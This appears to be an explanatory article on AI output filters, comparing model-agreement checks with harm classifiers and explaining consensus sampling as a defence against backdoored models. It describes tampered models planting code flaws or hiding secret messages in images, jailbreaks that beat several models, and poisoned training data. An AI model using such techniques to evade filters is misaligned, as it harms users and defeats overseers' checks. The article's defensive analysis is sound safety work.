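# Why AI output filters need a harm classifier that ignores whether models agree

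## Agreement and harm are two different questions about an answer

An output filter sits between an artificial intelligence (AI) model and its user and releases, blocks or replaces the model's answers. The model is usually a large language model, a program that answers questions or drafts documents by continuing a passage piece by piece, as it has learned to do from a very large body of text. Developers train such models to refuse dangerous requests, but the training sometimes fails, and a filter gives the operator a second chance to stop a dangerous answer.

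Any filter needs a rule for deciding which answers to release. One rule is to put the same question to several models and release the answer if they agree. Another is to pass the answer to a harm classifier, a model that reads a request, an answer or both and estimates whether the content breaks a written policy. These rules measure different things, so an answer can pass one and fail the other.

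Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison that the testing company ran with the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes where the checks happen. The user's request first passes an input guard, which looks for abuse, attempts to trick the model and attempts to extract personal data. The main model then writes its answer, and an output guard checks it before the user sees it. Some products run only one of these guards, and a single classifier can score the request and the answer in one call. The output guard matters most when an innocent-looking request leads to a harmful answer, as when an image generator turns an ordinary prompt into an inappropriate picture. It also adds delay, because the product may have to hold back the text until the check finishes.

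A filter that flags something can do more than refuse. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compares a guard that triggers a fixed refusal, a guard that adds a reason to the refusal, and its own design, which attaches a warning to the user's request and lets the main model answer. These guards inspect requests, but an output filter has similar options. It can block the answer, explain the block, or ask the model for a safer version. It can also abstain, meaning the system returns no answer.

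### Three forms of model agreement

Model agreement is the degree to which several models, or several samples from one model, give the same answer or assign it similar probability. It has three forms, which engineers use for different jobs.

The simplest way to use agreement is to choose one answer from several by vote. This works when answers are short and easy to compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. In *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, Kallem (2026) gave three small language models school mathematics and multiple-choice questions and had each model end with a marked final answer. Commas and units were removed so that the same number written in two ways counted as the same vote. Voting also works with a single model. The self-consistency method samples several lines of reasoning from one model and keeps the most common conclusion.

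The case for voting goes back to Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem, which shows that a majority of independent, competent voters becomes more reliable as voters join. Three independent advisers who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority about 90% of the time, but they also split in 48% of cases. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Fujie, 2026) shows that some visible dissent becomes almost certain as the panel grows, and that if each adviser's accuracy is below 80%, dissent approaches certainty faster than the majority's reliability does. So a split panel is weak evidence that anything has gone wrong, even on a plain question of fact.

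Free-text answers rarely match word for word, and for these engineers measure similarity of meaning. A separate program converts each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine similarity of two embeddings *a* and *b*:

similarity(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The numerator multiplies the two embeddings entry by entry and adds up the products, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of their lengths. A value of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. Kallem averages each answer's similarity to the others, sorts the answers into clusters, and records the share in the largest cluster.

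This second form is often used to spot invented facts. SelfCheckGPT, an earlier method that Kallem discusses, samples several responses from one model and checks whether they agree in meaning. The idea is that a made-up date or citation is more likely to change from sample to sample than a fact the model has learned well.

Kallem fed these similarity measures, along with other measures, into a model that learned to predict which answer was correct. The best version beat the strongest of the three language models by 4.6 percentage points of accuracy and a simple majority vote by 8.1 points. The test was small, with 200 questions from each of four benchmarks. The training data labeled each answer right or wrong, according to whether it matched a reference answer, but did not label any for harm. A high score therefore means only that an answer is probably correct, even if the answer is a set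 of instructions that nobody should hand out.

The third form uses probabilities instead of finished texts. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and multiplying the probabilities of the pieces in an answer gives the probability that the model would produce that answer. One simple measure of how far the models overlap on an answer is the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If three models give an answer probabilities of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.18, the measure is 0.15, and any of the three might well have written it. If the first model gives another answer 0.30 and the other two give it almost zero, the measure is almost zero, because only the first model is at all likely to write that answer.

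Requiring overlap between models helps against tampering. If an attacker has altered one model so that it slips a flaw into computer code, the untouched models will usually assign the flawed code a very low probability, so the system will rarely release it. Consensus sampling uses overlap in this way, releasing an answer with a probability that depends on how likely several models were to produce it. The practical obstacle is that the operator needs the models' probabilities, and some commercial services return only text.

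### Products that show users where models agree

In 2026 two companies released features called Model Council. Perplexity, an AI search company, announced its version on 5 February. According to Mint's *Perplexity unveils Model Council to compare answers across AI models*, the user picks three models, each answers separately, and another component builds a table showing where they agree, where they differ, and what only one of them raised. In its launch message, reproduced in LeBigData's *Perplexity lance Model Council* (2026), Perplexity promises "a more accurate, higher-confidence answer".

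Microsoft's version, Council, is part of Researcher, the research tool in its Copilot assistant. A model from OpenAI and a model from Anthropic each write a complete report, and a third model, acting as judge, summarises where the reports agree and diverge. Microsoft tells users that they can then choose or combine the results "with higher confidence". The launch post on the company's blog, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), reports a benchmark gain of 7.0 points for Critique, a related feature in which one model reviews and improves another's draft, but gives no measurement for Council.

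Some smaller tools also compare models' answers. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published llm-council in November 2025. According to his description, quoted in Language Log's *LLM Council* (2025), several models answer, then review and rank one another's work, and a "Chairman" model writes the final response. VentureBeat reports that he built it for fun and declined to support it. OneAnswerAI, a mobile product, uses agreement to decide what to release, rather than only displaying it. According to Foroudian's promotional listing, *OneAnswerAI compares AI models for answers*, it compares the outputs of three models and accepts only information that has their consensus.

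The makers of all these products make claims about accuracy and confidence. Even on those points, LeBigData cautions that a result can look more reliable than it is when several models converge. None of the makers claims that agreement makes an answer safe to give, but a reader could easily infer this from a screen showing three well-known models agreeing on the same text.

### Harm depends on content, context and policy

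Whether an answer is harmful depends on what it contains, who asked and why, and the policy, which is the set of written rules that define what content counts as harmful. Knowing whether an answer is true is not enough to tell whether it is harmful. A wrong date for a treaty is usually harmless, while instructions for making a weapon are dangerous because they are correct.

Judging harm requires looking at both content and context. The policy that Artificial Analysis wrote for some of the classifiers in its comparison separates requests for help with causing harm from "benign mentions", in which someone raises a sensitive topic for education, news, fiction or prevention. It allows a question about the deadliest terrorist attacks in history but not one about how to build a bomb, though both concern the same subject.

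Policies also differ. The Artificial Analysis policy explicitly allows a romantic scene between consenting adults. NVIDIA's instructions for one of its classifiers list sexual content, profanity and unauthorised advice among the unsafe categories, so the same scene could pass one check and fail the other. Huang and colleagues describe how a cautious guard in front of a product with looser rules, such as a creative writing assistant, refuses requests that the product's own policy permits. A harm classifier can only be right or wrong relative to a policy, which the operator has to choose.

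A harm classifier learns from examples that people or other models have labelled, and commonly returns a score, say between 0 and 1. The operator sets a threshold, and the filter blocks every answer that scores above it. Recall is the share of harmful answers that the classifier catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless answers that it flags. The example below uses invented counts of 1,000 answers, 100 of them harmful.

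| Threshold | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, released | Harmless, blocked | Harmless, released | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 45 | 855 | 90% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 70 | 30 | 9 | 891 | 70% | 1% |

Raising the threshold lets through 36 more harmless answers and 20 more harmful ones. Artificial Analysis suggests that consumer chat and creative tools lean towards fewer false alarms, and that clinical tools and child-safety systems lean towards higher recall. The balance between the two varies widely among real classifiers. When Huang and colleagues tested guards on requests, Meta's Llama Guard 3 correctly identified 96% of the harmful ones but only 57% of the harmless ones. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, correctly identified 89% of the harmful ones and 92% of the harmless ones.

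When harmful answers are rare, even a classifier with a low false-positive rate can block more harmless answers than harmful ones. If only 100 answers in 100,000 are harmful, the classifier in the first row of the table catches 90 of them but also blocks nearly 5,000 harmless answers.

### The four combinations

Agreement and harm are separate properties, so an answer can have either, both or neither. Models often agree on harmless answers. *When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026) describes a test in which Cody Collier collected 127,918 answers to everyday questions from 65 models from 30 companies. When asked which book would change the user's life, the models named Viktor Frankl's *Man's Search for Meaning* 73% of the time. Collier worked alone, and the work has not been peer reviewed, though Neely mentions that an independent recount found the same pattern. This agreement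 cannot show that the choice is correct, because the question has no correct answer.

Harmless disagreement is just as common. Magic Numbers' *AI Model Groupthink* (2026) describes a web tool that asks 12 models for their top three choices on any subject. For the colour of an adult's bedroom, Google's Gemini recommended terracotta, while the others chose green, cream and greige. The models' scores for agreement with the rest of the panel ranged from 0.32 to 0.59, where 1.0 means perfect agreement.

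Two invented cases show that an answer can be harmful whether or not models agree. In the first, a user asks how to secretly read a partner's private messages, and one model explains how while the others refuse. In the second, a user who has described an eating disorder asks for a stricter diet, and every model supplies one. The diet might be ordinary advice for someone else, but here it is harmful under the Artificial Analysis policy, which covers encouragement of eating disorders and instructions for them.

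| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Models agree** | Most models recommend the same book | Every model gives a stricter diet to a user with an eating disorder |
| **Models disagree** | Models recommend different paint colours | One model explains how to read a partner's messages; the others refuse |

A filter that releases whatever the models agree on handles two of these cases well, releasing the book recommendation and stopping the instructions for spying on a partner. It also needlessly withholds the paint colours, which is an annoyance, and releases the diet even though it is harmful.

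A stricter agreement rule does not block an answer that the policy counts as harmful if every model consulted gives that answer. The operator could require ten models to agree instead of three, or require complete agreement, and the answer would still pass. Unanimous harmful answers and unanimous harmless answers both get the highest possible agreement score, so no threshold on that score can separate them.

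A harm classifier should not treat agreement between models as a sign that an answer is safe. If agreement lowered the harm score, the score would fall most for harmful answers that all the models gave, and an agreement check has already let those through. An operator can still use an agreement check alongside the classifier to catch invented facts or a compromised model, provided that passing it cannot override a finding of harm.

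Developers train most widely used models to refuse dangerous requests, so several refusals would have to fail at once for the models to agree on a harmful answer. That should be rare if the models fail independently. But models that have learned from similar text and similar examples of refusal may well fail on the same requests, which would make unanimous harmful answers more likely.

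## Probability: when agreement lowers the chance of harm and when it does not

Releasing only the answers on which models agree makes harm rarer among the released answers if the models agree on harmful answers less often than on harmless ones. This condition comes from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Write H for "the answer is harmful" and A for "the models agree on it". Then

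P(H | A) / P(not H | A) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(A | H) / P(A | not H)]

The vertical bar means "given", so P(A | H) is the share of harmful answers on which the models agree. The left-hand side is the odds of harm among answers that pass the agreement check. The right-hand side multiplies the odds of harm before the check by the ratio of the agreement rate on harmful answers to the agreement rate on harmless ones. Passing the check lowers the odds of harm if this ratio is below 1, leaves them unchanged if it is exactly 1, and raises them if it is above 1.

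In a hypothetical example, a system produces 10,000 answers, 100 of them harmful, and the models agree on 80% of the harmless ones. The filter therefore releases 7,920 harmless answers, and the share of released answers that are harmful depends on how often the models agree on the harmful ones.

| Agreement on harmful answers | Harmful answers released | Harmless answers released | Harmful share of released answers |
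|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 7,920 | 0.25% |
| 80% | 80 | 7,920 | 1% |
| 95% | 95 | 7,920 | about 1.2% |

Without a filter, 1% of answers are harmful. The agreement check cuts that share by three quarters when the models agree on 20% of harmful answers, leaves it unchanged at 80%, and raises it at 95%. At 95%, the number of harmful answers still falls from 100 to 95, but only because the filter withholds about a fifth of all answers. Withholding a fifth at random would have left 80 harmful answers.

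For questions of fact the ratio usually favours agreement. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, gives the reason: independently trained models tend to make different mistakes, so wrong answers scatter while the correct one collects votes. Liu also calculates where this stops working. The "shared-error floor" is the probability that all the models agree on one wrong answer, and in the simplest version of the calculation it is

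floor = P(all *M* models are wrong) × *s*^*M*

where *M* is the number of models and *s* is the chance that a model, when wrong, gives the one wrong answer that the others also tend to give. With four models and *s* = 0.5, the second factor is one sixteenth. Liu measured a floor of zero on two sets of competition mathematics problems, 3% on graduate-level science questions and 14.3% on a broad test with ten options per question, where wrong answers collide more easily.

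Harmful answers are likely to vary less than wrong ones. Correct instructions for making a poison resemble one another for the same reason that correct solutions to an equation do. If several models comply with such a request, they may well write much the same thing, which would put the equivalent of *s* close to 1. How often they agree on harm would then depend mainly on how often they fail to refuse the same request.

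A harm classifier targets harmful answers directly. Suppose the operator adds one with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate to the 80% case. It stops 72 of the 80 harmful answers, leaving 8, and also blocks about 79 of the 7,920 harmless ones. The agreement check alone had not changed the harmful share of released answers, but the classifier cuts it from 1% to about 0.1%.

That calculation assumes that the classifier's recall is still 90% on the harmful answers that the models agreed on. If those answers also confuse the classifier, and its recall on them is only 50%, then 40 harmful answers get through. So the operator needs to know how often the models fail on the same request, and how often the classifier fails on those requests too.

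### How often two components fail together

Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of dangerous requests on which two models fail by giving a harmful answer. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between their failures, which is 0 when the failures are independent and positive when they tend to fall on the same requests. Then

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

The formula follows from the definition of correlation. Each model scores 1 on a request where it fails and 0 otherwise. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both models fail, so the average product is the joint failure rate. Subtracting p₁p₂ from it gives the covariance, and dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)), gives ρ. Solving for the joint failure rate produces the formula.

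If each model fails on 5% of dangerous requests and the failures are independent, both fail on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of them. A correlation of ρ = 0.5 between the failures adds 2.375 percentage points, so both fail on about 2.6%, more than ten times as many. When one model fails, the other then has a 52.5% chance of failing too, instead of 5%. A correlation of only 0.05 nearly doubles the joint failure rate, to 0.49%.

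Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply this identity to pairs of safeguards around a language model and point out two limits. The identity holds only when both safeguards judge the same input, but in a real product one may alter the text before it reaches the next. Also, ρ can reach 1 only if the two failure rates are equal, so the same value of ρ can mean different things for different pairs.

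### Independently written programs that failed together

Engineers faced this problem decades before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other, and a voting step takes the majority output. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, using 27 programs by students at two American universities. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. A program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. In 1984 the researchers ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the outputs with those of a carefully checked reference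 program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to about 127 tests with two or more failures. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence.

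Some of the shared faults came from misunderstandings that capable people easily share. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. Shared teaching does not explain the overlap, since every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. The researchers did not blame the specification either, which had already been corrected after an earlier experiment.

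Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why programs can fail together even when their authors never communicate. For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the share of all the programs that people might write which would fail on *x*. This is a measure of how hard the input is. Two programs chosen at random both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)², so on any one input they are independent. Averaged over all inputs, however, the joint failure rate is

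P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, when one program fails, the input is probably difficult, so the other program is more likely to have failed too.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give a contrived example of how often programs can fail together when some inputs are harder than others. Every program handles the same 99% of inputs correctly, and between 10% and 70% of programs fail on each of the remaining inputs. The average program fails on 0.58% of inputs. Two programs fail together on 0.37%, about 110 times the 0.0034% expected if their failures were independent.

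Under the same probability model, a larger panel can do worse than a smaller one. If an input defeats 70% of programs, a majority vote of three programs is wrong on it 78% of the time, and a majority vote of five is wrong 84% of the time. Adding voters makes the result worse on inputs that most programs get wrong. Adding AI models to a vote would likewise make the result worse on a request that gets past most models' refusals.

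Littlewood and Miller (1989) showed in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* that programs developed by deliberately different methods could fail together less often than independent ones would. They gave each method its own measure of difficulty, so the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula becomes the covariance between the two difficulties. This covariance is negative when the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance for a real system. Knight and Leveson's experiment showed a positive correlation, and the one negative example that Littlewood and colleagues cite came from an artificial test in which researchers had planted errors. They conclude that engineers have to measure the dependence between versions.

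AI coding agents, which write and test programs with little human help, have since made such measurements easier. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave these agents the missile specification. The 48 programs that passed the entry tests produced 429 joint failures in a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the faulty programs computed the circle that passes through three points, when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them. Using a different agent did not reliably prevent shared failures. Among 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems, 87 failed on exactly the same tests.

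Even so, voting cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 across every possible group of three. More than half of the original failures came from one bad program, which two correct programs would outvote. The worst groups still failed on 419 tests, because a majority vote fails whenever two of the three programs make the same mistake. In the older experiment, according to Littlewood and colleagues, the average group of three was about ten times as reliable as the average single program, though some groups were worse than some single programs.

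Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a wider range of tasks, using twelve models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs from different models raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. That share fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model.

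All these gains are in correctness, which the researchers could check against a known right output. Agreement between models lowers the chance of harm only to the extent that their refusals fail on different requests.

### Pairing a model with a harm classifier

Littlewood and colleagues also ask how likely code that guards other code is to fail at the same time as the code it guards. In an output filter, the harm classifier guards the model. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer to 5% of dangerous requests, and the classifier would miss a harmful answer to 10% of dangerous requests, for an overall recall of 90%. The joint-failure identity gives the following results.

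| Correlation between the model's failures and the classifier's | Dangerous requests that end in a released harmful answer | Share of the model's harmful answers that the classifier catches |
|---|---|---|
| about −0.08 | 0% | 100% |
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 25% |
| about 0.69 | 5% | 0% |

The same classifier can stop all of the model's harmful answers or none of them, depending on which ones it misses. The correlation cannot go above about 0.69 here, because at that value the classifier already misses every harmful answer the model gives. Recall on a general test set is therefore a poor guide to how well a classifier will work with a particular model, unless the test set includes harmful answers from that model.

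This is a reason to build the classifier differently from the model. Asking a second copy of the model whether its own answer is acceptable risks repeating the same misjudgement, while a classifier trained on labelled breaches of the policy may make different mistakes. But Littlewood and colleagues warn that a very different second version can be so unreliable that the pair ends up worse. In the example, a classifier that misses 40% of harmful answers, independently of the model, lets harm through on 2% of dangerous requests. The classifier that misses 10% lets harm through on only 1.2%, even at a correlation of 0.1.

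Alotaibi and Ahmed note that a second safeguard reduces harm whenever it blocks anything that the first one lets through, even if the two partly overlap.

### One blended score or two separate conditions

An operator who has both an agreement score and a harm score still needs a rule for turning them into a decision. One option is to blend them. Let *a* be agreement and *h* the harm score, both between 0 and 1. With equal weights,

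release score = 0.5*a* + 0.5(1 − *h*)

Suppose the filter releases any answer that scores at least 0.55. A unanimous answer with a harm score of 0.8 gets 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, so the filter releases it. With agreement of 0.4, the same answer would get 0.3, and the filter would block it. In general, the filter releases an answer whenever *h* is at most *a* − 0.1, so the limit on harm rises with agreement and reaches 0.9 for a unanimous answer.

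The alternative is to set two separate conditions, for example that *a* must be at least 0.7 and *h* at most 0.5. The unanimous answer with a harm score of 0.8 then fails the harm condition, and a high agreement score cannot offset that.

Raising the threshold of the blended score does not solve the problem, because the limit on harm still depends on agreement. At a threshold of 0.75, an answer with agreement *a* passes only if its harm score is *a* − 0.5 or less. A unanimous answer can therefore have a harm score of up to 0.5, as under the separate rule, but an answer with agreement of 0.6 needs a harm score of 0.1 or less, and one with agreement below 0.5 never passes. The filter would block many harmless answers because the models differ on them, and would still allow more harm in unanimous answers than in any others.

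The best argument for blending model agreement into the harm score is that it uses all the evidence. If models agree less often on harmful answers than on harmless ones, agreement is some evidence of safety, and Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much. Suppose that a harm score of 0.8 is an accurate probability (odds of 4 to 1) and that agreement adds information independent of the classifier's. If the models agree on 20% of harmful answers and 80% of harmless ones, agreement divides the odds by four and lowers the probability of harm to 50%. Few operators would release an answer with an even chance of being harmful. If the models agree on 80% of both kinds, the probability stays at 80%, and if they agree on 95% of harmful answers and 80% of harmless ones, it rises to 83%. The operator seldom knows which of these cases applies, especially when an attacker has written the request to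 get past several models at once.

Separate conditions block more harmless answers, because each answer has to pass both. In the example with 10,000 answers, the agreement check withholds 1,980 harmless answers, and the classifier blocks about 79 more while stopping 72 harmful ones. The number of additional harmless answers blocked could be anywhere from 0 to 99, because the classifier wrongly flags 99 in total and the agreement check may have already withheld any number of them.

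Requiring agreement accounts for most of the harmless answers blocked in this example. The classifier alone would release 10 harmful answers instead of 8, but it would block only 99 harmless answers instead of about 2,059. An operator who wants the agreement check has to justify it by the factual errors or tampering that it catches.

Each added condition can block more harmless traffic, and measuring the conditions one at a time may understate how much they block together. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated from separate measurements that their stack of seven safeguards would refuse 60% of harmless requests. When they ran the whole stack, it refused 83%.

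## Consensus sampling: a proof that depends on some models being safe

Some harmful answers contain nothing a harm classifier can find. A computer program can look correct and still hide a planted security flaw, and a picture of a cat can carry a secret message in its fine detail. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, argue that no amount of inspection solves this problem. They cite Fred Cohen's 1987 result that detecting malicious code such as viruses is computationally intractable. They also cite Zamir's 2024 steganography scheme, which can hide any message in a language model's output so that no efficient test can tell the result from ordinary output. Rewording a text often destroys a hidden message in practice, but some other schemes hide messages that nobody can remove without changing what the text means.

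Agreement between models can help here, as it does against a single model altered to write flawed code. An untampered model is very unlikely to draw the exact picture of a cat that encodes a particular credit card number, so consensus sampling would rarely release it. Kalai and colleagues adapted the idea from work on copyright by Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), who trained models on separate sets of data and released only outputs that all the models could have produced.

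The method sometimes discards the best answer, because it can't tell whether an answer that only one model would give comes from a brilliant model or a malicious one. Kalai and colleagues accept this drawback and give an example from cryptography. The American standards agency NIST approved a random-number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, that looked like the most elegant option. Years later, it emerged that the generator contained a backdoor, a hidden weakness that gave the National Security Agency access.

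### The algorithm

The operator supplies *k* models and chooses two numbers. One is *s*, the number of models assumed to be safe, and the other is *R*, the maximum number of rounds. The operator does not need to know which models are the safe ones. For each prompt, the algorithm does the following:

1. It picks one of the *k* models at random, and that model writes an answer *y*.
2. It computes the probability that each of the *k* models assigns to *y* and sorts these probabilities from smallest to largest.
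3. It divides the average of the *s* smallest probabilities by the average of all *k*, and releases *y* with a probability equal to the result.
4. If it does not release *y*, it starts again with a new draw. After *R* rounds without a release, it abstains.

Write p₍₁₎(*y*) for the smallest probability that any model assigns to *y*, p₍₂₎(*y*) for the next smallest, and so on. The chance of releasing *y* once the algorithm has drawn it is

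acceptance(*y*) = [(p₍₁₎(*y*) + … + p₍ₛ₎(*y*)) / *s*] ÷ [(p₁(*y*) + … + pₖ(*y*)) / *k*]

This is never more than 1, because the average of the smallest values cannot exceed the average of all of them. Two invented cases illustrate this, each with three models, two of which are assumed to be safe.

| Probabilities assigned to the answer | Average of the two smallest | Average of all three | Chance of release once drawn |
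|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.307 | about 3% |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 100% |

In the top row, one model assigns a probability of 0.90 to an answer that the others would hardly ever give, as might happen if it had been tampered with. The algorithm draws this answer in about 31% of rounds but releases it only about 3% of the time when it does, so the chance that any one round ends with its release is 1%. This is the same as the chance of getting the answer from either of the other models alone. It would still be 1% if that model had assigned the answer a probability of 0.50 instead of 0.90.

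In the bottom row, the algorithm releases every answer it draws, whether a bread recipe or instructions for making a poison.

### The theorem and why it holds

Let U be any set of unsafe answers, and let pᵢ(U) be the probability that model *i* gives an answer in U. Kalai and colleagues prove that

P(the algorithm releases an answer in U) ≤ *R* × (average of pᵢ(U) over the *s* safest models)

The proof calculates the probability that a round releases *y*, which requires the algorithm to draw *y* and then accept it. The probability of drawing *y* is the average of all *k* probabilities, which is also the denominator of the acceptance formula. Multiplying the probability of drawing *y* by the probability of accepting it cancels this average and leaves the average of the *s* smallest probabilities.

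For any group of *s* models, the average probability of *y* is at least the average of the *s* smallest probabilities, so a round releases *y* with at most the group's average probability. Adding this up over all the answers in U shows that a round releases an unsafe answer with at most the group's average probability of giving one. Running up to *R* rounds multiplies this bound by at most *R*. The bound holds for every group of *s* models, including the safest group.

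The theorem holds for every prompt and every choice of U, even if nobody has specified what U contains. It also does not require most of the models to be safe. If *s* is 1, the guarantee depends only on the safest model, but any one hostile model can then block almost every answer by putting its probability on other outputs.

Kalai and colleagues also prove that no other way of choosing answers from the same probabilities can abstain less often than this algorithm without increasing the worst-case risk. The worst case here is taken over which models are safe.

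### Abstention and the need for overlap

A system that never answers satisfies the theorem, so the operator also needs to know how often the algorithm abstains. Let *Z* be the probability that a single round releases an output. The algorithm abstains if all *R* rounds release nothing, which happens with probability (1 − *Z*)ᴿ.

How large Z is depends on the overlap between the safe models. To calculate the overlap, take the lowest probability that any of them assigns to each possible answer, and add these up over all answers. Identical models have an overlap of 1, and models that never give the same answer have an overlap of 0. With three models, two of them safe,

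P(abstain) ≤ (1 − overlap / 2)ᴿ

The general version replaces 2 with *s* and uses the largest overlap among any *k* − *s* + 1 of the safe models. Unlike the theorem on risk, it requires a majority of the models to be safe.

If the two safe models overlap by 0.2, the bound on the probability of abstaining is 0.9ᴿ after R rounds. After 10 rounds, the algorithm may still abstain up to 35% of the time. Getting the bound below 1% takes 44 rounds, which also raises the limit on risk to 44 times the safe models' risk.

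An overlap of 0.2 may be optimistic for long answers. If one source of random bits produces ones 50% of the time and another produces them 52% of the time, their overlap is about 0.87 over 64 bits, about 0.11 over 6,400 bits, and less than one in a million over 64,000 bits. Small differences between language models, such as how often they use a punctuation mark, can build up in the same way. Kalai and colleagues point out that a good model tends to continue whatever convention the first half of a text used, which should slow the decline, but Vyas and colleagues found little overlap even between models trained by identical methods.

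Kalai and colleagues suggest several ways to increase overlap, such as having a small, trusted model write the final answer from short hints supplied by larger models. They leave most of this to future research. Overlap should already be higher for tightly constrained answers, such as the yes-or-no decisions and chemical formulas they mention. But harmful answers, such as the formula of a nerve agent, can be just as tightly constrained as harmless ones.

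### Planted backdoors and prompts that work on many models

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the method's limits, which follow from the theorem. If all the models produce unsafe answers to a prompt, the algorithm will too. It offers no way to train a safe model, and it does not cover harms that build up over several conversations or across society.

The guarantee is also weak when the safe models are only fairly safe. In a talk also titled *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai (2025) guessed that today's models might have about a 5% chance of being jailbroken by a specially written prompt that gets past their refusals. He said that multiplying that chance by 10 does not leave a very useful guarantee. With 10 rounds, the method would only guarantee that the risk is at most 50%.

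The actual risk can come close to that limit. In a deliberately extreme example, three models each refuse a dangerous request 95% of the time and give the same harmful answer 5% of the time. Each model words its refusals in a way that the other two would never use. The algorithm rejects every refusal, because at least two models assign it a probability of zero, and accepts the harmful answer whenever it comes up. Over 10 rounds it releases the harmful answer 40% of the time, compared with 5% for a single model, and abstains the other 60%.

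In this example, the models agree more on harmful answers than on harmless ones, which is the worst case of the condition from Bayes' rule. Real refusals are often short and formulaic, so they probably overlap much more than these do. If all three models used the same refusal, the algorithm would release the harmful answer 5% of the time, which is no better than using one model.

Kalai expects the method to be more useful against planted flaws, hidden messages and backdoors, where an untampered model should be extremely unlikely to produce the unsafe answer by accident. If that chance is one in a billion, 10 rounds raise it to at most one in a hundred million. A jailbreak that works on many models raises the probability of harm in all of them, while a backdoor in one model leaves the others unchanged.

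An attacker who slipped poisoned text into data that most developers use could plant the same backdoor in several models, which might leave too few safe models for the guarantee to help. The guarantee also requires accurate probabilities. Kalai and colleagues check that a model's probabilities for the next piece of text add up to 1, and warn that an attacker who can misreport them could cause harm that their analysis does not cover.

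### Two experiments with hidden messages

The revised version of the paper reports two small tests. One used random 64-bit strings instead of language. Two of its three sources were safe; one produced ones and zeros equally often, and the other produced slightly more ones. The unsafe source fixed certain bits, at positions set by a secret key, to encode a message of between 1 and 16 bits. Kalai and colleagues ran 20,000 trials for each combination of message length and number of rounds, with up to five rounds.

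The algorithm suppressed long messages much more strongly than short ones. A random string contains a given one-bit message half the time, so even the safe sources often counted as unsafe, and the algorithm had little basis for rejecting such strings. A given 16-bit message appears by chance in only about one in 65,000 strings, so its presence is a much clearer sign of tampering. More rounds reduced abstention, as the formula predicts.

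The other test used images. The researchers gave 30 short prompts, such as "a lighthouse during a storm", to Janus-Pro-7B, an openly available image model. Two sources produced ordinary images, and a third used Zamir's scheme to hide an invented 20-digit credit card number in each image. The images with hidden numbers looked normal, but the decoder recovered the full number from all 150 of them. Picking one of the three sources at random would give an image with a hidden number a third of the time.

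| Rounds | Abstention observed | Abstention expected from the formula | Images with a hidden number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 23% | 25% | 0% |
| 3 | 10% | 12.5% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | about 6% | 0% |

The algorithm never released an image with a hidden number, but with only 30 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the unsafe rate extends to 12%. The theorem gives a far smaller upper bound, because an ordinary image would decode to a particular 67-bit number about once in 10²⁰ tries.

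The expected abstention rates in the table assume an overlap of 1, because both ordinary sources sampled from the same model with the same prompt. Real systems would combine different models, so there would be less overlap and more abstention. The unsafe source was also unusually easy to reject, because it assigned a probability of 1 to its own image and 0 to everything else. Kalai and colleagues describe the experiment as a sanity check, and it does show the algorithm stopping ordinary-looking images that a harm classifier given only the picture would have had no basis to reject.

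The protection applies to one answer at a time. Kalai and colleagues prove that a tampered model can leak at most log₂(*R* + 1) bits through each answer, which is about 2.3 bits with four rounds. At that rate an attacker would need at least 29 images to leak the 67-bit number, but a busy service could produce that many in minutes.

### Limits on what any filter can detect

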